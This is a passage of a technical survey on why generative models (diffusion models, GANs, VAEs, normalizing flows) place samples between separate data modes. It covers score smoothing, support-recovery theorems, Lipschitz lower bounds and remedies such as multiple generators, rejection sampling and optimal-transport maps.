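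Most of these samples are close to a training point. With κ = 2 and a starting variance of 0.04, a sample ends within 0.5 of the centre only if it starts within 0.3 of it. That requires noise of at least 3.5 standard deviations, which happens about 0.02% of the time, so only about 1% of the in-between samples land in the middle half of the gap. More than half of the in-between samples end within 0.1 of −1 or +1.

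The noise level at which smoothing begins strongly affects where the samples fall. If it begins at t = 0.16 instead, with κ still 2, about the same share of samples land between the points, 2.1%. But 43% of those now land in the middle half, because the noisy points are more spread out when smoothing begins.

### How good an approximation the ramp is

Chen did not choose the three-piece score only because it is easy to solve. Among all functions whose squared error, scaled as in the table, is below a limit ε, consider the one with the least total bending. A network trained with weight decay should favour something like it. Chen proved that for any ε below 0.015 and a large enough κ, the three-piece score stays within the error limit at sufficiently low noise, and its total bending is less than

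1 + 8√ε

times the minimum.

This is closer to optimal when κ is larger. The bound allows about 16% more bending than necessary for κ = 3 and 86% more for κ = 2. The theorem does not apply when κ is below about 1.9, so it does not cover the first row of the table. It therefore supports the model best where smoothing is mild and in-between samples are rare. It also does not prove that gradient descent finds the ramp, since a function with a different shape could bend almost as little.

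The setting is also very simple, with fixed training points evenly spaced on a straight line and the same κ at every noise level below t₀. A real network may approximate the score better at some noise levels than at others, which would change both the share of in-between samples and their positions. The percentages illustrate the mechanism but do not predict an image model's error rate.

### Why the results are clean blends

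Chen's analysis shows that smoothing slows the sampler only in some directions, which is why its outputs do not still contain noise. When the two training points lie in a plane at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both have a second coordinate of 0, so the exact score in that direction is −x₂/t. Smoothing leaves this score unchanged because it is linear in x₂, so the sampler removes the noise in that direction at the usual rate, in proportion to √t.

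With κ = 2, a point at (0.3, 0.2) when t = 0.04 moves to (0.4, 0.1) when the noise standard deviation halves, to (0.45, 0.05) when it halves again, and ends at (0.5, 0). The second coordinate goes to zero exactly as it would with the exact score, but the first stops short of a training point.

The same holds in any number of dimensions if the training points lie on a line. For two pictures, a sample at 0.5 would be a noise-free double exposure, with 75% of one picture and 25% of the other. If the exact sampler were stopped early, each sample would instead be a training picture with some noise left on every pixel.

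Other ways of making a score less extreme do not have this advantage. For example, limiting its size everywhere also weakens the pull towards the line, which leaves the samples scattered around it.

The straight-line model does not explain the pictures with two full-strength squares. A network that processes images in small patches can combine parts in ways that a smoothed score on whole pictures cannot.

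### What trained networks do

Chen trained networks with one hidden layer to fit the exact score for the points −1 and +1 at t = 0.05, using different amounts of weight decay. Chen reports that stronger weight decay gave a gentler slope in the middle. To imitate the learned curves with the three-piece score, Chen adjusted δ by hand to four values between 0.35 and 0.65, which correspond to κ between about 1.5 and 2.9. If each network kept the same κ at all lower noise levels, between 0.2% and 6% of its samples would fall between the points.

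A second experiment compared samples generated with the exact score, the three-piece score with κ = 1.2, and a network trained with strong weight decay. The training data were four evenly spaced points on a line in the plane, and all three samplers started from 20,000 noisy copies of these points at t = 0.02. With the exact score, the samples collapsed onto the four points. With the other two, they collapsed onto the line but remained spread out along it, and the network's samples were much closer to the three-piece score's than to the exact score's.

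With n evenly spaced points, the share of samples that fall between them is about 2(n − 1)/n · Φ(−κ), because every inner point has a gap on both sides. That gives roughly 17% for this experiment. The near-optimality theorem does not cover κ = 1.2, so the agreement with the network is additional evidence for the ramp.

Smoothing also occurred when Chen trained small networks without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on their weights. The training data were 4, 8 or 16 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The samples fell along nearly straight lines between neighbouring points and formed a regular polygon. In a perfect polygon, the middle of each side is 0.29 inside the circle for 4 points, 0.08 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. These samples are good approximations that improve with more training points if the true data lie all around the circle, but if only the four corners of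 the square are valid, every sample along its sides between the corners is a hallucination.

Chen found similar interpolation for 36 or 64 training points on part of a sphere, placed in a space of up to 20 dimensions. These experiments still used small networks and simple shapes. Aithal and colleagues observed the same smoothing in networks trained on Gaussian mixtures, where each mode has some width.

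Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to curved surfaces in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*. They found that smoothing the score spreads probability mainly along the surface where the data lie, but they studied the smoothed distribution at a fixed noise level and did not follow the sampler down to zero noise. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026), which also smooths the exact score instead of training a network, adds that the result depends on suitable assumptions and on the width of the smoothing.

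### Softening the weights on purpose

If networks generate new samples because they smooth the score, then smoothing it further should reduce copying. Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing what the network learns. The exact denoiser gives each training example a weight that falls exponentially with its squared distance from the noisy point. They divided the exponent by a temperature T, so that more distant examples count for more. In the two-point example, this would turn tanh(x/t) into

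tanh(x/(T·t)).

For a noisy point at 0.3 with t = 0.04, a temperature of 10 lowers the output from almost exactly 1 to about 0.64. Unlike Chen's ramp, this function still becomes a jump as t goes to zero, unless the temperature T rises fast enough to prevent it. With a moderate temperature, the output therefore still settles on one training example, but later in sampling.

Zhou and colleagues observed this delay when they sampled without a network, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a schedule of 116 noise levels. With the ordinary weights, a single training image held more than 95% of the weight by the 35th step, when the sample was still very noisy. At a temperature of 500, this happened much later. At 1,000, no training image ever reached that share, but many of the resulting pictures had no recognizable content.

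Networks trained on softened weights were more stable. On the cat and caracal pictures, Zhou and colleagues counted a sample as a copy if the second-nearest training image was at least 1.5 times as far away as the nearest. The ordinary model produced 128 copies in 1,000 samples, and models trained on softened weights produced 4 to 11. Simply withholding the noise level from the network, which makes it learn one score for all noise levels, reduced the number to 92.

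Too much smoothing damaged the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model had an FID of 6.5. FID rose to 50.8 with a high temperature and weights spread over the 100 training images with the most similar pixels. When Zhou and colleagues instead chose the 100 neighbours by their features in an image classifier, FID was 8.0 at the same temperature. Images with similar features are more likely to show similar things, so a score that averages over them does less harm.

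Some pictures from the smoothed models mixed classes. Zhou and colleagues describe a "frog car", a "cat dog" and a "blue horse" as examples of creative generalization. The blue horse still shows a single CIFAR-10 class. But if every valid picture has to do that, the frog car and the cat dog are samples between modes, and the same smoothing that reduced copying produced them.

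## When an error in the denoiser moves samples off the support

The smoothed denoiser leaves some samples between the training points, but many other errors change only how often each mode appears. Whether an error moves samples off the support depends on how fast it shrinks as the noise vanishes, and on whether it also shrinks in the gap between modes, where the network gets hardly any training.

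### Errors that change only the frequencies

Suppose the learned score differs from the exact score by e(x, t). The denoiser's output equals x plus t times the score, so its error is t · e(x, t). If the score error stays below a fixed limit, the denoiser's error goes to zero as the noise does. In the two-point example, a constant score error of 1 shifts the denoiser's output by 0.04 at t = 0.04 and by 0.0001 at t = 0.0001. Early in sampling, this error can push a sample towards the other training point, but the sample still ends on one of the two.

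Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, proved a general version for the stochastic sampler. Compare a sampler that uses the exact score with one that uses the learned score. Both follow random paths from high noise to low, and the score error along a path determines how much more or less likely the path is under one sampler than under the other. If this ratio stays under control all the way to zero noise, every outcome that is impossible for one sampler is also impossible for the other. Their outputs then have the same support. It is enough that

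E[ exp( ½ ∫ |e(xₜ, t)|² dt ) ] < ∞.

The integral adds up the squared score error along a path, and E is the average over all paths. This is called Novikov's condition. An error that never exceeds M always satisfies it, because the average is then at most exp(M²T/2), where T is the starting noise variance. Samples can therefore leave the support only if the score error grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

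The theorem does not guarantee that samples land on each data point with the correct frequency. In one of Pidstrigach's examples, the data were nine evenly spaced points on a circle. The sampler started from a Gaussian centred too far to the right, and a constant error pushed every sample downwards. The samples still ended on the nine points, but more often on those at the lower right.

The theorem applies to whichever distribution the exact score belongs to. If the model has the same support as the true distribution, it never hallucinates, but if it has the same support as the training set, it only copies training examples.

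Pidstrigach tested the second case on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 by computing their exact score and adding an error of 1 to each pixel's component. The samples were almost white, because the error made bright images more likely, but each was a near copy of a training image, at a distance of about 0.07. This is about 0.0013 per value when spread over the 3,072 pixel values, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. An error of −1 produced near copies of almost black training images.

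Along 2,560 sampling paths, a trained network's score was at first very close to the exact score of the training set, but the difference exploded as the noise vanished. Pidstrigach also estimated the exponential average from 12,000 paths. The average stayed finite for a constant error of ½ per pixel value but exploded for the network.

We cannot distinguish an infinite average from a very large one using a finite number of paths, especially when a few extreme paths dominate the average. The network generates images outside the training set, which is better evidence because the theorem rules this out for any error that satisfies the condition. This evidence doesn't show whether the new images are valid.

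### How fast the smoothed score's error grows

An error can grow without limit as t approaches 0 and still satisfy Novikov's condition. For example, if it grows as t^(−1/4), its square grows as 1/√t, which has a finite integral. The borderline is an error that grows as 1/√t, because its square grows as 1/t, which has an infinite integral.

Chen's three-piece score, in which the ramp begins κ noise standard deviations from each training point, is on this borderline. Suppose that noise has moved a point z standard deviations from +1 towards −1. If z is greater than κ, the point is on the ramp, and at low noise its score error is about

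(z − κ)/√t.

The share of noisy points on the ramp is Φ(−κ) at every low noise level, so the average squared error is a constant divided by t, about 0.0058/t for κ = 2. The integral of this error down to zero noise is infinite. Because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, the average in Novikov's condition is also infinite, and the guarantee no longer applies.

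This kind of growth can also occur without the ramp. Many networks predict the standardized noise z, and the score estimate is minus that prediction divided by √t. If the prediction error stays the same size as the noise level falls, the score error grows as 1/√t. To satisfy the condition, a network would have to predict z more and more accurately as the noise level fell.

Failing the condition does not prove that samples leave the support, and the theorem covers the stochastic sampler, while Chen's solved model uses the deterministic one. But we can check directly that the stochastic sampler also leaves samples in the gap. If κ = 2 and a point is at the midpoint when t = 0.01, the smoothed score pushes it outwards only weakly, and little noise remains to be added. The finished samples have a standard deviation of about 0.14 around the midpoint, while the training points are at a distance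 of 1 from it. Points rarely reach the midpoint at such low noise, but the probability is not zero, so the output no longer has the same support as the data.

The integral diverges very slowly. If smoothing begins at t = 0.04 and sampling stops at a noise standard deviation of 0.002, the lowest level that Karras and colleagues used, the accumulated squared error averages only 0.067. Each further tenfold reduction in t adds about 0.013. We can therefore use the theorem to determine whether the support can change, but not to estimate how many samples leave it.

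### Growing errors that still lead to the data

An error that grows as t approaches 0 can be harmless. Suppose the only training point is 0 and the learned score is 10% too strong everywhere, −1.1x/t instead of −x/t. Noisy points are typically √t away from 0, so the error is about 0.1/√t and fails Novikov's condition. Every sample still ends at 0, because the score always points toward 0 and becomes strong enough to bring the sample there.

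*Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (Alieva, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proved this for data spread over a smooth, closed surface. With the usual stochastic sampler, samples end on the surface with probability 1 if the relative error of the score is below some limit smaller than 50% at every point and noise level. The exact score away from the data grows as 1/t, so the absolute error is allowed to grow that fast too.

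They have a similar result for a sampler that takes finite steps, each reducing the noise variance by the same factor. If the relative error stays below some fixed limit under 100%, the distance to the surface shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

The surface may consist of separate pieces, so the theorems also apply to data with a gap. But the error limit must hold inside the gap, where the ramp exceeds it. The scores halfway between the midpoint and +1, with κ = 2, are as follows.

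| Noise variance t | Exact score at x = 0.5 | Smoothed score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 12.5 | 75% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 102 | 98% |

As the noise vanishes, both scores point towards +1 and grow, but the smoothed one grows too slowly. Its relative error at this point approaches 100%, so the error eventually exceeds any fixed limit below 100%.

The ramp satisfies the condition close to the training points. At z standard deviations from a training point, its relative error at low noise is about 1 − κ/z, which stays below 50% until z reaches 2κ. For κ = 2, that is four standard deviations, and only about 3 in 100,000 noisy points lie further toward the gap. A network could therefore meet the 50% limit on nearly all its training inputs and still exceed it in the gap, where the error can move samples off the support.

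The requirement is also stricter than necessary. If the network learned a sharp boundary at 0.1 instead of 0, its score would point the wrong way between 0 and 0.1, and the relative error there would exceed 100%. Samples would still end on a training point, though sometimes a different one.

Alieva and colleagues call the set of points with more than one nearest data point the cut locus. In the two-point example, it is the midpoint. They trained a network on a curve in the plane and started samplers from a grid of positions. Samplers that started near the cut locus needed more steps to come within 0.05 of the curve, and repeated runs from the same starting position varied most there.

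### Learning the surface before the frequencies

Other work explains why a network might locate the data well and still get the frequencies wrong. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expanded the log density of noisy data near a smooth surface. At low noise, it is approximately

−(distance to the surface)²/(2t) + log(data density at the nearest point),

plus a term for the curvature and a constant that depends on t. The first term grows without limit as t falls, while the second stays the same. At t = 0.0001, moving 0.05 away from the surface lowers the log density by 12.5, whereas halving the data density lowers it by only 0.69.

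From this they derived two conditions on the score error. If the worst error grows more slowly than 1/t, the samples concentrate on the surface. They also reproduce the frequencies if the error goes to zero. An error that stays constant is compatible with any smooth distribution on the surface.

Finding the surface requires the denoiser's error to go to zero, and finding the frequencies requires it to go to zero faster than t. For example, a denoiser error of 0.001 at t = 0.0001 is small compared with most features of the data, but it corresponds to a score error of 10, which can severely distort the frequencies.

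Li and colleagues also trained a network on points distributed unevenly around an ellipse. They held the noise standard deviation at 0.01 and ran a sampler that repeatedly follows the score and adds noise, until the distribution of its samples stopped changing. The final distribution differed substantially from the data's, even though the data were simple. The experiment shows how hard it is to learn the frequencies of points along the curve, but it does not test whether samples appear between separate modes, because an ellipse is a single closed curve.

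The theory covers separate modes only under a demanding assumption. Li and colleagues measure the worst error over a region that contains the data and nearly all the samples. Any two points in this region must be joined by a path inside it, so if the data consist of two separate pieces, the region must include a path across the gap. At low noise, the exact denoiser jumps where the nearest data point on this path changes from one piece to the other.

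The denoiser's worst error can vanish there only if the network learns the jump. The theorem therefore assumes the accuracy that a smoothed network lacks. One lemma in the proof assumes a connected surface, but its argument would also work for separate pieces, so connectedness is not the main obstacle.

Li and colleagues acknowledge two more differences between their theorem and ordinary training. Training reduces the average squared error, not the worst error. The theorem also covers only the score of the finished distribution, not how a network's errors accumulate during sampling.

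In *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Shen, Hsieh and He (2026) added the number of training examples, N, to the theory. They assume a smooth, connected surface with k dimensions, and measure its smoothness by a number β. The training examples cover the surface with gaps of about N^(−1/k). The model's samples can cover it at a resolution of about N^(−β/(4k)), which is finer when β is greater than 4. With a million examples, k = 10 and β = 6, and ignoring constants, the resolution is about 0.13 for the samples and 0.25 for the training examples. In their experiments, the distance from samples to the surface fell early in training, while the network still copied few training examples.

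"Covering" here means that every part of the surface receives at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has in the data. This limits how much of the data the model can miss, but not how many samples it can put elsewhere.

This matters for data with a gap because of what Shen and colleagues assume about the network. Their assumptions use the reach of the surface, which is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest data point. For the points −1 and +1, the reach is 1. When the noise variance is below a quarter of the reach, they use a deterministic sampler and allow only scores that point towards a smooth surface near the training examples. The score is zero at any point further than half the reach from every training example.

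If we applied this to the two-point example, the score would be zero between −0.5 and 0.5, and any point there at t = 0.25 would stay where it is. About 16% of the noisy points are in that region. This does not contradict the theorem, because the two-point data are not connected, but it shows that learning the surface near the data is not enough to move samples out of the gap.

### An upper limit on the share of stray samples

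The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. The data distribution assigns probability zero to the region outside its support, so the share of generated samples there is at most the total variation distance between the model and the data. Real data can fall in the hallucination set H_ε with a small probability, such as two in a billion for the six-sigma rule, so the bound for that set is the total variation distance plus this probability.

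*Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (2022) proved that, for a stochastic sampler, this distance is at most a constant times

√KL · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + L·m₂·h) · √T + ε_score · √T.

The first term accounts for the error from starting with pure noise instead of the fully noised data. It depends on KL, which measures how far the clean data are from a standard Gaussian, and on T, the duration of the noising process. The second term accounts for the error from using a finite step size h. In this term, d is the number of dimensions, m₂ measures the overall size of the data, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact score. The third term accounts for the network's score error, whose root-mean-square value is ε_score.

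Unlike the results about learning the surface, this bound uses the average error over noisy data, which is close to what training reduces. Large errors at rarely visited points affect few samples.

We can calculate a limit for the ramp by the same kind of argument. If the starting distribution is correct and the steps are infinitely small, the total variation distance is at most ½√A, where A is the average accumulated squared score error. With κ = 2, smoothing from t = 0.04, and a final noise standard deviation of 0.002, A is 0.067 and the limit is about 13%. In Chen's deterministic model, 2.3% of samples fall between the points. The two samplers differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the limit is still informative. The limit would reach 100% only after almost 300 further tenfold reductions in the noise variance.

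*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training* (2023) allows the average squared score error to grow in proportion to 1/t, as it does for the ramp. It also shows that the score may be badly wrong on a small share of noisy points. Such theorems can guarantee that samples between modes are rare, but a network can meet their conditions and still generate some.

The bound can be uninformative when the data lie on a thin surface. Suppose the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane and the model generates the same distribution 0.001 higher. The set of points on the original line has probability 1 under the data and 0 under the model, so the total variation distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the model's line were 1,000 higher. As Pidstrigach points out, such distances are meaningful only if the supports overlap to some degree.

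The formula has the same problem because it assumes a finite Lipschitz constant at every noise level, including zero. In the two-point example, the slope of the exact score at the midpoint is about 1/t² at low noise, or 100 million at t = 0.0001. The KL divergence is also infinite, because a Gaussian assigns zero probability to a thin surface.

### Blur around the data and samples in the gap

The usual remedy is early stopping, which here means ending the sampling at a small positive noise level, not ending the training early. Theorists then compare the output with slightly noised data, which have a density everywhere. *Improved Sample Complexity For Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer Access* (2025) bounds the total variation distance between the two in its main theorem. According to the paper, a bound for the clean data would need further assumptions about them.

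Even with the exact denoiser, stopping early leaves a little noise in the samples. If sampling stops at a noise standard deviation of 0.002, a CIFAR-10 sample is about 0.11 from the nearest training image, because the small errors in its 3,072 pixel values add up. Almost every such sample is outside the support under the strict definition, although the difference is too small to notice. The threshold ε, or a tolerance for small distances, keeps these samples from counting as hallucinations.

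Shen and colleagues give a limit for the thickness of the blur. If a deterministic sampler starts at noise variance t₀ close enough to the surface, stops at τ, and the denoiser's error near the surface is at most η, then the final distance is at most

√2 · η + (starting distance) · √(τ/t₀).

With a starting distance of 0.1 and a denoiser error of 0.001, reducing the noise variance 100-fold gives a limit of 0.011. Reducing it 10,000-fold gives a limit of 0.0024, most of which now comes from the denoiser's error.

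Lowering the noise further does not move samples out of the gap. For example, the point that the ramp carried from 0.3 to 0.5 stays at 0.5 however far the noise falls. Lowering the noise can therefore distinguish blur, which shrinks towards the data, from samples between modes, which stay where they are.

### A lower limit based on the smoothness of the score

Bhosale and colleagues approached the question from the other side and looked for the least density that a model must have outside the data. Let x be a point at distance d from the support. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the model's density there is at least

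C · exp(−S·d − L·d²/2).

C is the lowest model density on the support, S is the largest size of the model's score in a region around the support, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that score.

The proof follows the straight line from x to the nearest data point. The score is the slope of the log density, so a bound on the score limits how far the log density can fall over a distance d. For example, if S = 10, L = 100 and d = 0.2, the exponent is −2 − 2 = −4, so the density at x is at least 1.8% of C. If L is 50, the exponent is −3 and the minimum rises to 5%.

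Bhosale and colleagues conclude that a score with a low Lipschitz constant L forces probability to leak out of the support, and that raising L should reduce the leakage. The first conclusion is reasonable if C and S stay the same. The second does not follow, because raising L only decreases the lower bound on the density, which allows the density to be smaller but does not guarantee that it will be.

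A model with an extra, narrow mode in the gap is a counterexample. Suppose it puts 10% of its samples in a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, centered at the midpoint between −1 and +1. The slope of its score there is −10,000, so L is at least 10,000 and the exponent at the midpoint is below −5,000. The proposition's lower bound on the density at the midpoint is therefore almost zero, even though 10% of the samples are close to it.

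The Lipschitz constant L is unnecessary in the proposition as stated. S limits the score along the whole line from the data to x, so the log density can fall by at most S·d, and the density is at least C · exp(−S·d), which is 13.5% of C in the example. The term with L would be useful only if S limited the score on the support alone.

The proposition also concerns the score of the finished samples, which can differ greatly from the network's score at low noise. In Chen's deterministic model with κ = 2 and smoothing from t = 0.04, the score of the finished samples (the slope of their log density) is 10.5 at x = 0.5. The network's score at the same point is 102 when t = 0.0001, and it keeps growing as the noise falls. Evidence for the training method of Bhosale and colleagues, which makes the network's score steeper, therefore has to come from experiments.

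## Why a single continuous map puts samples between modes

GANs, variational autoencoders (VAEs) and normalizing flows turn noise into a sample in one pass through a network. The network is a continuous function, so if it generates samples in two separate modes, it must also generate some between them. The same argument applies to trained diffusion models, but because they take many steps, the share of in-between samples can be far smaller.

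### Connected noise, connected output

A GAN's generator turns a vector of Gaussian noise into a picture. A VAE's encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. The decoder generates a new picture when it is given Gaussian noise in place of a code. A normalizing flow is an invertible network, which makes it possible to compute the probability density of its outputs.

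*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) explains why GANs generate samples between separate modes. The argument assumes that the support of the noise is connected, so we can move from any noise vector to any other without leaving the support. It also assumes that the generator is continuous, so its output never jumps as the noise changes gradually. Suppose one noise vector produces a sample in the first mode and another produces a sample in the second. As we move in a straight line between the two vectors, the output has to cross the gap between the modes. If the modes are −1 and +1, for example, the output passes through every value in between.

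These outputs also have a positive probability, because Gaussian noise can fall anywhere and the map is continuous. If the map sends one noise vector into the gap between modes, it sends all sufficiently close vectors there too. Training can lower the probability of drawing one of these vectors but cannot reduce it to zero.

The argument matters only if the data have a gap between modes. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) argues that datasets with class labels often do, but gives video as an exception, because consecutive frames barely differ even when the action label changes. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) treats the question as open for natural images, and suggests that one-pass models may do well on photographs of faces because faces do not form well-separated modes.

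### How much probability the bridge carries

Suppose the data are spread evenly over two intervals, from −1 to −0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, with a gap of 1.6 between them. The noise is standard normal, and the generator has a Lipschitz constant of 100, which means it can stretch the distance between two noise values at most 100-fold. The noise must therefore change by at least 1.6/100, or 0.016, for the output to cross the gap. If the output increases steadily with the noise and the two modes get equal shares, the noise values that map into the gap are centred on 0, where the normal density is 0.399. The probability of generating a sample in the gap is then at least 0.016 × 0.399, or about 0.64%.

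More noise dimensions do not help. Take any set of noise vectors with probability p and add every vector within a distance r of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the enlarged set has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

and that a flat boundary achieves this minimum. The vectors for one mode must be at least D/L away from the vectors for the other, where D is the width of the gap and L is the Lipschitz constant. The region between them is least likely when it is a flat strip, as in one dimension. With equal shares, the minimum probability in the gap is

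2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1.

| Lipschitz constant | Minimum share in a gap of width 1.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.64% |
| 1,000 | 0.064% |

The generator can reduce this minimum by putting fewer samples in one mode, because the strip then moves away from the centre of the noise to a region of lower density. With a Lipschitz constant of 100 and 99% of samples in one mode, only about 0.04% need to fall in the gap. Khayatkhoei and colleagues conclude that a GAN may drop modes for this reason.

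Salmona and colleagues proved a general version for any set A of outputs. If P is the model's distribution and A_r contains every point within a distance r of A, then

P(A_r) ≥ Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(P(A))).

From this they derived a lower bound on the total variation distance between the model and data with two separate modes. If the larger mode has probability λ, the distance is at least

Φ(D/(2L) + Φ⁻¹(λ)) − λ.

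In the worked example, the bound is 0.32%, half the share that must fall in the gap, because the proof uses only half of the gap's width. The bound holds whatever shares the model gives to the two modes, so a model cannot avoid it by dropping one mode.

Reproducing Gaussian modes exactly requires a much larger Lipschitz constant. For two equally weighted Gaussians with means −m and m and a standard deviation of 1, their result shows that the constant must be at least exp(m²/2), which is about 90 for m = 3 and 5 × 10²¹ for m = 10.

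The problem gets worse with more modes, because each mode needs its own region of noise and more regions have more borders. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) studies precision, the share of generated samples that fall inside the support of the data. It proves that precision falls to zero as the number of modes the model covers grows, if the noise regions are equally likely and the gap width and Lipschitz constant stay fixed. In a two-dimensional experiment with 25 widely spaced modes, precision was already close to zero.

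### What trained GANs and VAEs do

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from two Gaussians centred on −m and m. The VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator had the same architecture. For m = 10, the VAE placed many samples between the modes. The GAN did not, but it missed parts of the distribution. The diffusion model had neither problem.

The GAN had reached a much larger Lipschitz constant than the VAE. Both networks put about as few samples between −m/2 and m/2 as their Lipschitz constants allowed, so the theoretical minimum predicted their behavior well. When spectral normalization, a common way to stabilize GAN training, limited the generator's Lipschitz constant to 1, the generator concentrated on a single mode. With larger constants it covered both modes, but training became less stable.

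They also made 10,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 3 and 10,000 of one handwritten 7, which form a mixture of two Gaussians in 784 dimensions. The VAE and the GAN failed to reproduce the noisy images. The diffusion model kept the two digits apart but generated them in the wrong proportions. It also got the proportions wrong on a dataset of all the 3s and 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

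Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained a GAN on four separate line segments, and in all five runs it joined them into one connected shape. They then trained a GAN on 20,000 photographs of faces and 20,000 of bedrooms. It generated faces and bedrooms, but also images that combined the two.

### Ways to break the connection

One remedy is to use several generators so that each can cover a different mode. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained an extra network to identify which generator produced a picture, and trained the generators to make this easy. Ten equally weighted generators still failed on the four segments, because some had to share a segment and left parts of it uncovered. When the model also learned how often to use each generator, it stopped using the unnecessary ones and recovered the segments. On the faces and bedrooms, the model with learned weights had an FID of 7.67, compared with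 8.30 for a single generator, and the combined pictures no longer appeared in the displayed samples.

Another option is to replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture's support is still connected, so a continuous map still produces points between the modes, but those points can come from noise that is rarely sampled.

Tanielian and colleagues instead kept the trained GAN and rejected some of its samples. A generator that puts few samples in the gap must change rapidly there, so they estimated how much each output changes when the noise changes slightly, and discarded the most sensitive outputs. On a mixture of nine Gaussians, keeping the least sensitive 70% gave almost perfect precision. On MNIST, the rejected pictures included digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6. The team compared this method with the other two remedies, using a digit classifier's features to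 measure precision and recall (the share of real data that the model covers).

| Model on MNIST | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 91.2% | 93.7% | 24.3 |
| One generator, 10% of samples rejected | 92.5% | 92.9% | 26.9 |
| One generator, 20% of samples rejected | 93.3% | 91.8% | 33.1 |
| Mixture of Gaussians as noise | 89.0% | 93.6% | 31.7 |
| Several generators | 93.4% | 92.3% | 16.8 |

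Rejection raised precision but lowered recall and worsened FID, so it also removed valid pictures. Several generators matched its precision without discarding any samples, but rejection needs no retraining. Tanielian and colleagues also applied it to BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, where it worked best for varied classes such as soap bubbles.

Normalizing flows face a stricter limit because their inverse is continuous too. According to Salmona and colleagues, Cornish, Caterini and colleagues proved in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2020) that the output's support must have the same topology as the noise's support. A flow therefore cannot turn a Gaussian into a ring exactly, even though a ring is connected. For a flow to approximate separate modes arbitrarily closely, the Lipschitz constant of its inverse must grow without limit. Loaiza-Ganem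 and colleagues explain that Cornish and colleagues' remedy was a mixture of infinitely many flows, with a random continuous index that selects the flow.

### Why many steps loosen the limit

A deterministic diffusion sampler with a continuous network and a finite number of steps is also one continuous map from noise to output. Salmona and colleagues point out that the same is true of a stochastic sampler if we treat all its noise vectors as one long Gaussian vector. The connectedness argument therefore applies to both. It fails for the exact denoiser only in the limit of zero noise, where the denoiser's slope at the midpoint becomes infinite.

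A diffusion model generates each sample in many steps, and the Lipschitz constants of successive steps can multiply. If each of 20 steps doubles the distance between two nearby points, together they stretch it by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. In the worked example, a Lipschitz constant this large would lower the minimum share of samples in the gap from 0.64% to about 0.00006%. This probably explains why the diffusion model of Salmona and colleagues put fewer samples between the modes than their GAN, even though its score network had a smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator.

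But a low minimum doesn't guarantee that few samples fall in the gap. In one dimension, a deterministic sampler with small enough steps keeps the points in order, so the slope of the whole map at the midpoint equals the density of the starting noise there divided by the density of the resulting points there. For training points at −1 and +1, and starting noise rescaled to variance 1, the slope of the exact sampler's map at the midpoint reaches about 54,000 by t = 0.04.

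If Chen's smoothed score with κ = 2 takes over at this point, the rest of sampling stretches distances in the middle region by a total factor of only 1.67, however many steps it takes. The complete map then has a Lipschitz constant of about 89,000. Any map with that constant must put at least about 9 samples in a million between the training points, but this one puts 2.3% there. The share is so much higher because the map is extremely steep only near the midpoint and much less steep close to the training points, where most of the in-between samples land.

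The finding that diffusion escapes the limit on one-pass models is compatible with Aithal and colleagues' later discovery of in-between samples. Salmona and colleagues compared histograms and the share of samples in the middle region, which can detect the large differences between a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. Aithal and colleagues used 100 million samples, which could also reveal rare errors. If one sample in 100,000 fell between modes, a set of 10,000 would probably contain none, while 100 million would contain about 1,000.

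### Replacing part of the sampler with a jump

In *DPM-OT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute mode mixture in diffusion models to the continuity of neural networks. They argue that a map from noise to separate modes has to jump at the borders between them, and that a network can only approximate this map with a continuous one.

Their method replaces the early part of sampling with a discontinuous map. A program first adds noise to every training image, up to an intermediate level, and stores the noisy images y₁, …, yₙ. For new starting noise z, the map returns the stored image with the largest value of

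z · yᵢ + hᵢ.

The program adjusts the numbers hᵢ until the map returns every stored image equally often. The result is an optimal transport map, which moves the noise by the smallest possible average squared distance. A pretrained diffusion network then removes the remaining noise. If the stored images were −1 and +1, the map would return +1 for positive noise and −1 for negative noise.

Li and colleagues measured mode mixture by running an image classifier on about 50,000 generated CIFAR-10 pictures per method. They counted a picture as mixed if the classifier gave at least two classes a probability above a threshold each. In the following table, NCSNv2 is the diffusion model whose network DPM-OT reuses, EDM is the model by Karras and colleagues, and DDIM and DPM-Solver are faster samplers.

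| Method | Network evaluations | Mixed at a 10% threshold | Mixed at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSNv2 | 1,160 | 17.75% | 11.10% |
| DDIM | 100 | 7.69% | 4.83% |
| DPM-Solver | 20 | 7.65% | 4.79% |
| EDM | 27 | 3.16% | 1.96% |
| DPM-OT | 5 | 1.40% | 0.85% |
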